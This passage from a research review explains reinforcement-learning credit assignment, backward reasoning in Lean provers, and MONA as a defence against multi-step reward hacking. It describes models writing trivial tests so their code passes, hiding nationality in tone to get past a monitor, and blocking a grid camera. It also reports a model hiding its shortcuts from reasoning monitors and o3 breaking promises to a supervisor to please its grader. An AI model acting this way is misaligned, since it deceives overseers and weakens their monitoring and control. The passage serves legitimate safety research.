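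Token-level credit may still be useful if it takes less compute to obtain. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) extracts a reward for each token from an existing process reward model, without sampling continuations. Training with these rewards beat plain GRPO in all 40 combinations of model and benchmark, and reached GRPO's best score in a third to a quarter of the training steps. The step count doesn't measure how much time the method saves.

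### Credit from hindsight

Other methods have the model process its own attempt again with extra information. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) gives the model feedback such as an error message, or a successful attempt at the same problem, and has it predict each token of the failed attempt again. Training then moves the predictions the model makes without this information towards those it makes with it.

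The rule for writing towards a planned rhyme also explains why this might work, if the goal is success instead of a rhyme. If a token has a probability of 0.2 in advance and 0.4 given that the attempt succeeded, writing it doubled the chance of success. A model that knew each token's exact probability given success could therefore calculate its credit without sampling continuations.

A language model that reads feedback does not necessarily compute that probability. *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value* (2026) points out that the model's scores measure how a prediction changes when the model sees more context, rather than how the outcome changes when the token changes. In that study's tests, the 10% of tokens the model was least certain about received 57% to 71% of the credit, though their scores carried the least information about the quality of the reasoning.

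*Hindsight-Privileged RLVR* (2026) gives hindsight a smaller role. The reward alone determines whether an attempt's tokens become more or less likely, and hindsight determines only the size of each token's change. The method needs one attempt per problem instead of eight. With an 8-billion-parameter model, it trained 1.2 times faster than GRPO on maths and 2.3 times faster on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text. It was more accurate than GRPO on maths and less accurate on code and ALFWorld.

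### Backward chaining in a number game

In all these methods, the model writes from left to right, and training assigns credit backward. But the model can also reason backward within the text it writes, as in "to get this, I first need that". *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) distinguishes forward from backward reasoning in its instructions for classifying reasoning steps. Rewriting an expression counts as forward reasoning, and working out from the goal what a variable must satisfy counts as backward chaining.

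In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) looked for backward chaining in Countdown, the number puzzle that Teoh and colleagues also used. In one problem, the goal is to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4. A backward chainer might notice that 32 is 8 × 4, then look for a way to make 8 from the other three numbers and find 30 − 25 + 3.

Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, two models of the same size, both started with low scores. After 250 steps of PPO, Qwen reached about 60% and Llama only 30%. Before training, Qwen already checked results, backtracked from failed attempts, set subgoals and worked backward from the goal more often than Llama did.

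To test whether the habits caused the difference, Gandhi and colleagues first fine-tuned the models on solutions that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote to display chosen habits. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. Training on solutions with the right habits but wrong answers worked just as well. Training on empty reasoning, or filler of the same length, left Llama at about 30% to 35%, so extra tokens alone did not help.

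The evidence that backward chaining itself helps is weak, because every set of examples that included it also included backtracking, and examples of backtracking alone produced large gains. When Llama started with all four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking but weakened backward chaining and subgoal setting. Backward chaining survived when backtracking was the only other habit in the examples.

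Countdown may be too small for working backward from the target to help much. Late in training, Qwen tried one combination after another until it hit the target, which is practical with a handful of numbers. Working backward could save more effort on a problem with more possibilities, but Gandhi and colleagues did not test this.

### Starting from a partial solution

A reverse curriculum starts training near the end of a solution, though the model still writes its reasoning forward. *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (Xi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapts the method that Salimans and Chen used for Montezuma's Revenge. The model first receives most of a correct solution and writes only the ending. It then receives less and less of the solution, until it has to write everything. The checker still scores only the final answer, but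 when the model starts near the end, few steps could have caused a failure.

Moving the starting point back through each solution in stages was only slightly better than ordinary reinforcement learning, and performance dropped sharply at each change of stage. The final method, R³, instead mixes all the starting points, usually five or six per solution, throughout training. It raised Llama2-7B's average score on eight reasoning tasks by 4.1 points over ordinary reinforcement learning.

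Most of the gain therefore came from practising at many points along a solution rather than from taking them in reverse order. Order probably matters less here than in Montezuma's Revenge because the model had already trained on worked solutions and, unlike random play in the game, could sometimes succeed from the beginning.

### Training a model to choose a direction

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Reverse Thinking*, trained models to choose between forward and backward reasoning, start the answer with a label for that choice, and then reason in that direction. To make training examples, the researchers had DeepSeek-R1 turn ordinary maths problems into "backward" ones and solve them from the end.

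Reinforcement learning then rewarded the model for a correct answer, for a short solution if the answer was correct, and for choosing the label that a separate classifier judged best for the problem. Early in training, the program assigned many of the labels so that the model practised both directions equally. It gradually stopped assigning them and let the model choose.

The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B. AIME is a high-school competition, and the last row is the researchers' own test set.

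| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after | Chose backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 96.4% | 97.2% | 1,870 | 987 | 12% |
| MATH-500 | 93.6% | 94.8% | 4,621 | 2,795 | 30% |
| AIME | 66.7% | 66.7% | 12,058 | 9,421 | 22% |
| Backward questions | 90.3% | 93.0% | 4,852 | 3,022 | 79% |

The answers became much shorter, but this is not good evidence for backward reasoning, because the reward favoured short correct answers whether the model reasoned forward or backward. The gains in accuracy were small. Of the 171 problems in the three public tests that Liu and colleagues had identified as easier to solve backward, the model solved about 153 before training and about 158 after.

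The last column partly reflects choices the model learned from the classifier. The study also uses "backward" broadly. In a third of its own test set, the model has to find an error in a solution, which doesn't require working back from a goal.

Without such training, reasoning backward can be difficult for models. In *Exploring Backward Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ranaldi and Pucci (2025) asked models to reconstruct a question from its answer. The models could not always do it, but instructing them to reconsider the structure of the problem helped.

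### Goals and subgoals in Lean

Formal proof makes the direction of reasoning easier to see. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a small trusted program, the kernel, can check. People usually write these proofs with tactics, which are commands that change the list of goals still to prove. The proof is complete when no goals remain.

The parcel rule from the discussion of backward chaining makes a three-line proof:

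```lean
theorem may_ship (paid address ship : Prop) (hp : paid) (ha : address)
    (rule : paid → address → ship) : ship := by
  apply rule
  exact hp
  exact ha
```

The theorem assumes that the parcel is paid for (hp), that it has an address (ha), and that a paid parcel with an address may ship (rule). The goal is "ship". The tactic "apply rule" replaces this goal with two subgoals, "paid" and "address", just as regression replaces a subgoal with an action's preconditions. The next two lines prove these subgoals using hp and ha.

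A "have" step works forward instead:

```lean
  have h : address → ship := rule hp
  exact h ha
```

The first line combines two known facts into a new one, that the parcel may ship if it has an address. The goal remains "ship" until the second line proves it.

A program that searches for a tactic proof therefore searches forward and backward at once. It starts from the present list of goals and applies tactics until the list is empty, which is forward search over proof states. Logically, though, many of those tactics work backward from the theorem's conclusion. Search in Suda's dual planning tasks was likewise both forward and backward.

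Working backward also lets a prover postpone choices. *Nazrin* (2026) calls this style common in Lean and gives the example of a limit proof that needs a suitably small number δ. The prover leaves δ blank, works back from the inequality it has to prove, and fills in a value once it has found the conditions δ must satisfy.

### AlphaProof

*Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that treats proving theorems in Lean as a game. The state is the list of known facts and remaining goals, and an action is a tactic. Each tactic gives a reward of −1, so shorter proofs score higher. A 3-billion-parameter network suggests tactics and estimates the value of a state, and a tree search like AlphaZero's uses both.

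The search has to change when a tactic splits a goal into subgoals. Any one successful tactic is enough to prove a goal, but the prover has to prove every subgoal. AlphaProof values a split state by its hardest subgoal, so if one needs two more tactics and the other needs five, the return is −5, not −7.

Unlike a Rubik's Cube solver, a prover can't make its training problems by working outward from the finished state, an empty list of goals. *What are the Right Symmetries for Formal Theorem Proving?* (2026) explains that tactics can discard information and that several statements may lead to the same state, so tactics generally can't be reversed. Hubert and colleagues instead used a language model to translate about 1 million written problems into some 80 million Lean statements. A mistranslation did no harm, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove it.

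The network first trained on code, mathematical text and about 300,000 tactics from human proofs. It then learned from its own attempts, which Lean checked. By the end of training, it could solve about 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems with 300 simulations per problem. Earlier versions could not reach that level even with far more search.

Extra computation at inference still helped. Extending the search from two minutes to 12 hours on one of Google's TPU chips raised the solve rate by more than 10 percentage points on Olympiad problems and on problems from the Putnam, a university competition. For problems still unsolved, AlphaProof generated many variants, such as simpler or more general versions, and trained on them before trying again. This added another 15 points but took far longer.

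At the 2024 Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest one in the competition. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a geometry program, it scored as well as a silver medallist, though it needed days of computation.

While solving a problem, AlphaProof searches forward through proof states, often by reasoning backward from the theorem, and on the hardest problems it also continues training. It therefore does not fit the formula "backward in training, forward at inference".

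### Which direction provers favour in 2026

Provers that work tactic by tactic, such as AlphaProof, tend to work back from the goal because Lean does. Many language models instead write a whole proof in one pass, which favors forward steps. According to *Thinking Machines* (2025), people usually write mathematics forward, and forward steps are easier for language models to express than the branching subgoals of a backward proof.

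Some systems encourage this style. *ProofCompass* (2025) has a language model choose up to five key steps from an informal proof and state them in Lean as "have" steps. The prompt in *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) requires the model to put every helper fact in a "have" step, though perhaps only to keep the whole proof in one block.

These examples suggest that provers that write whole proofs rely heavily on forward steps, but they do not show which direction is more common overall. A "have" step can also combine the two directions, because it sets an intermediate target, much like a known bottleneck in a search, which the prover may then prove by working backward.

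## MONA: training that stops later reward from shaping earlier steps

Lean's kernel accepts only valid proofs, so a prover has little chance of earning reward for anything else. Few tasks have such a strict checker. When the reward only roughly measures what the designers want, a system may score well by doing something they would object to. Researchers call this reward hacking. Some hacks take several steps, and an overseer who checks one step at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them.

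An agent can come to carry out such a scheme in two ways. In training, reward may have passed back from the end of the scheme to its first step, as it does along the corridor in temporal-difference learning. The agent then takes the first step because similar steps led to reward before, even if nothing in its computation represents the later reward. Or it may look ahead at inference, foresee the reward and act to get it. Changing how training assigns credit can keep the agent from learning the habit, but it may not stop an agent that can already look ahead, so an overseer has to find the plan, for example by reading the model's written reasoning.

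Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval) at Google DeepMind. The method changes how training assigns credit.

### Two objectives for the same step

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns to choose the action a_i in state s_i that maximises

r(s_i, a_i) + E[ γ r(s_{i+1}, a_{i+1}) + γ² r(s_{i+2}, a_{i+2}) + … ]

where E is the average over what may happen next. Under MONA, it learns to maximise

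r_I(s_i, a_i) + r_A(s_i, a_i)

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the approval, an overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. The second formula includes no later rewards.

Setting the discount factor γ to 0 would also remove the later rewards, but in the corridor it would leave A, B and C with a value of 0 forever. Approval supplies the missing reward, because an overseer with a map can see that the step from A to B is useful and reward it without waiting for the agent to reach the exit.

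Suppose an agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. An overseer scores the tests from 0 to 1, and the reward for the program is the fraction of those tests it passes. Rewards are not discounted.

| Agent's first step | Overseer's score | Tests passed later | Credit in ordinary training | Credit under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes thorough tests | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
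| Writes trivial tests | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

Ordinary training teaches the agent to write trivial tests, because they make the second step easy, while MONA teaches it to write thorough ones. This works as long as the overseer rates the trivial tests no higher than the thorough ones, even without noticing the trick. If the overseer had rated the trivial tests 0.95, MONA would also have taught the agent to write them.

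In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah describe this as replacing "foresight-via-optimization" with "foresight-via-reward". Process reward models also score each step, but ordinary training then adds the later scores to the credit for earlier steps. MONA leaves those later scores out, though a step's own score still affects everything within that step. For a language model, one step may be a whole response, and its score then affects every token in the response.

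Farquhar and colleagues also analyse the agent's incentives with a causal influence diagram, which shows which variables affect others. They prove that an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward, whereas a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the present state, reward and approval. A MONA agent could therefore still gain by misleading the overseer about its current step.

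### Code tests, loans and a camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two methods in three environments built to make multi-step hacking easy to see. They define a hack as multi-step if at least two of its steps are necessary. In each main comparison, both methods received the same rewards and differed only in whether later reward counted towards earlier steps.

The first environment was the programming task in the example. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, wrote ten tests and then a program. Another model scored whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem well. With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but very simple, and programs that passed them. It earned more reward than the MONA-trained model but did worse on a separate set of high-quality tests. This held across ten training runs of each method. Both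 models tried simple tests during training, so MONA did not succeed merely because its model never discovered them.

The model was already good at programming, so the researchers told it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement. They believe this affected what it explored, so the size of the difference is a poor guide to ordinary training.

In the second environment, the same kind of model had to judge loan applications without using the applicant's nationality. It first rewrote the application, then decided from the rewritten version alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewrite. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time.

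The MONA-trained model scored about 70%, the highest score it could achieve without nationality. The ordinary model scored almost perfectly because it had learned to encode nationality in its tone, which the monitor hardly ever caught. One application came from a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. The ordinary model described this as a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only the nationality to English, it wrote that the same figures left very little disposable income. Changing nationalities this way sharply reduced the ordinary model's score but left the MONA model's score about the same, so only the ordinary model's decisions depended on nationality.

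If a slanted summary would sway any reader, the first step alone might be the hack. To check, the researchers paired the summary writer with a decision-maker that did not learn. Ordinary training first produced a hack that needed little coordination between the steps, then a better one that depended on both steps learning together.

The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. An agent that first blocks the camera with a box can push both boxes in and collect the reward twice. Each box adds 1 to the reward and each step subtracts 0.01. If the intended route took 5 steps and the hack took 15, the agent would earn 0.95 for the intended route and 1.85 for the hack.

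With a planning horizon of one step, the agent pushed in one box and stopped, but with a long horizon it learned to block the camera. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) republished the project's results for a neural-network agent. Ordinary training led to hacking 91.5% of the time and the intended behaviour 7.7% of the time, while MONA led to hacking 0.0% of the time and the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time.

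The approval in this grid came from the values of a policy that already did the task properly. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a short horizon removes the hack, but it doesn't show that a person could supply such approval for a hard task.

### Where the approval comes from

The overseer's judgement must not depend on what actually happens after the step. Farquhar and colleagues showed why by changing the loan task so that a frozen copy of a model finished each application and its result served as approval for the summary. The summary writer again learned to signal nationality through its tone, because the frozen model responded to that signal.

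This rules out step-credit methods such as VinePPO, whose scores depend on whether the finished solutions are correct.

Farquhar and colleagues rank ways of constructing approval by how much they depend on outcomes. In the safest, the overseer imagines finishing the task personally and approves only steps that would help, which limits the agent to plans the overseer could carry out. They expect it will often be better for the overseer to judge how useful a step looks if the agent continues the task, since judging a plan is easier than making one. An overseer could also consult a prediction market, but its traders might notice the hidden nationality and predict a high score without mentioning that the method was unwanted. In the method that depends most on outcomes, the overseer plays out the whole task, observes the reward and gives it as approval, which recreates ordinary reinforcement learning.

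MONA can also use a longer planning horizon, counting the rewards from the next few steps before adding approval. This objective resembles an n-step return, with the overseer's judgement in place of a learned value. In Camera Dropbox, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all when approval was unreliable. Even with very noisy approval, some horizons let the agent do the task but were too short for it to learn the hack.

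Heath tested learned approval. One classifier estimated the chance that a step belonged to intended behaviour, another estimated the chance that it belonged to the hack, and the approval was the first estimate minus the second. The best version never hacked, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Heath attributes the low rate to too little training. The run lasted 1,536 steps, whereas the original experiments used about a million.

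An agent that rarely finishes the task has little opportunity to hack, so the absence of hacking is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. The second classifier also needed examples of the hack to learn from, while MONA is meant for cases where nobody can recognise a hack.

### Good plans that look bad

An agent trained with MONA will not learn a good plan if its overseer cannot recognise it as good. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which AlphaGo played in its second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players thought the move was a blunder and understood only after the game that it was brilliant. An overseer scoring it in advance would probably have given it a low score.

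In Go, losing such moves would have no benefit, because winning is exactly what the designers want. When the reward is unreliable, a plan the overseer doesn't understand may score well because it is brilliant or because it exploits a flaw in the scoring, and the overseer can't tell which. Farquhar and colleagues consider the loss worth accepting for systems far more capable than people. In 2025 they advised against using MONA on current systems and recommended better monitoring first.

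A MONA-trained agent can still surpass its overseer. It may propose a step that the overseer can see is useful but would not have thought of, or work much faster than a person. It can also explain its step before the overseer scores it, although this gives it more ways to make a bad step look good.

### Criticisms and replies

MONA does not prevent hacks that fit into one step. In the programming task, some models wrote code that checked for each test and returned the expected answer. The researchers discouraged this with a penalty for long programs. They argue that single-step hacks are easier to detect and usually less dangerous, if designers make the steps small enough to judge. For a very capable system, a safe step might have to be very short.

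A commenter on the blog post by Farquhar and colleagues expected that an agent trained this way to use a computer would learn to impress its judges but get little done. One of the researchers replied that a judge could see the history of the task, and perhaps the immediate result of each click. A judge who wrongly approved one click could then reward the agent for going back at the next step, so the researcher expected the agent to be inefficient but not useless, though neither had tested this.

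Another commenter asked whether the overseer could simply choose the actions itself. The reply was that MONA raised the true score in both language-model environments, so training improved on the starting model. The loan task is better evidence for this than the programming task, because in the programming task the overseer was stronger than the deliberately weakened agent.

A third question was why AI companies were not already using the method if it worked. Part of the answer, in early 2025, was that there was little serious reward hacking to prevent. There is more now. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) notes that when the evaluator METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. But MONA still has not been tested on realistic long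 tasks. The original team found multi-step training of language models too hard to set up at the time and has since moved on to other work.

The most serious limit is that MONA may not stop a model from using look-ahead it already has. A MONA-trained model that had learned to plan internally, as the Sokoban network did, and had a goal of its own could take a step that commits it to a later scheme. Training would not reward the later payoff, but it would not necessarily penalise the step either if the step looked good to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and credit the concern largely to Richard Ngo's *Arguments Against Myopic Training*.

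In Camera Dropbox, MONA training removed a hack the agent had already learned, which was to block the camera. But this was a trained habit in a small grid, so the result is weak evidence about how MONA would affect a model that works out a new scheme for itself.

### Penalising what a model writes

A plan made at inference is easiest to catch if the model writes it down, so developers have a reason to monitor written reasoning. Penalising bad plans there may make the model less likely to mention them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google's penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also covered the model's written reasoning. By the end of the run, the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them had risen from 11.2% to 36.4%.

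*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes more of the result from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Signs of reward hacking in the solutions increased by 26%, while words about hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning. If the number of hacks rose in line with those signs, there were 126 hacks at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46. In a similar run where the penalty no longer took the reasoning into account, mentions of hacking stayed about as frequent throughout.

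The comparison supports Google's explanation that the penalty made the model less likely to mention its shortcuts. The run was small and separate from any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

The result doesn't show that the model wanted reward or meant to hide anything. Penalising certain words in training makes them less likely, whether or not the model understands why. The silence could therefore be a habit, like the first step of a hack in ordinary training. The result also doesn't show how the model found the shortcuts it didn't mention. It may have planned them in its activations or followed patterns that had earned reward before.

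Removing the penalty doesn't guarantee that the model will state all its reasoning either. In one loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so the model earned reward for mentioning nationality. It still left nationality out and signalled it through its tone. They suspect that the model learned this hidden method first because it was reluctant to mention nationality even before this training.

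More recent tests suggest that reading a model's reasoning is becoming a less dependable way to monitor it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, used a test that doesn't depend on what a model writes in its reasoning. Changing a model's belief about what will earn reward should change its behaviour if it acts on that belief, but not if it acts from a fixed habit.

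They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who wanted honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The conflict matters because a model that learned only about the grader might assume its developers wanted the same thing.

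In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, but could finish its programming task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader wanted the task finished | Believed the grader wanted honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

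A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, showed a similar change. Fourteen programming tests also used harmless style preferences, such as single or double quotation marks. On average, later versions sided more with the grader against users, company leaders or an invented European law. The model's choices changed much less over training when two of those others conflicted, so later versions had not simply become better at absorbing documents. The trend was clear in some tests and mixed in others.

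These results are better evidence of a goal connected with reward than Google's, because the model's belief about the grader changed what it did. Some representation of what earns reward must have been affecting its choices at inference. But the researchers' definition covers both a model that values reward for its own sake and one that seeks it for some other purpose, and the test can't distinguish them. The tasks were mostly short, so the results don't show that the model makes long plans to get reward. The rising trend comes from one training run, with no matching run under MONA or any other method.

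Højmark and colleagues have more direct evidence that training can cause the change. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained two open models on programming tasks that they could pass by editing the tests. In one style test, the shift towards the grader's preference was larger after this training, rising from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

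MONA might not prevent this, because it also rewards a model for pleasing a judge, and the model could learn to aim for the judge's approval at each step. MONA would remove only the training reward for using one step to get a better score at a later one.
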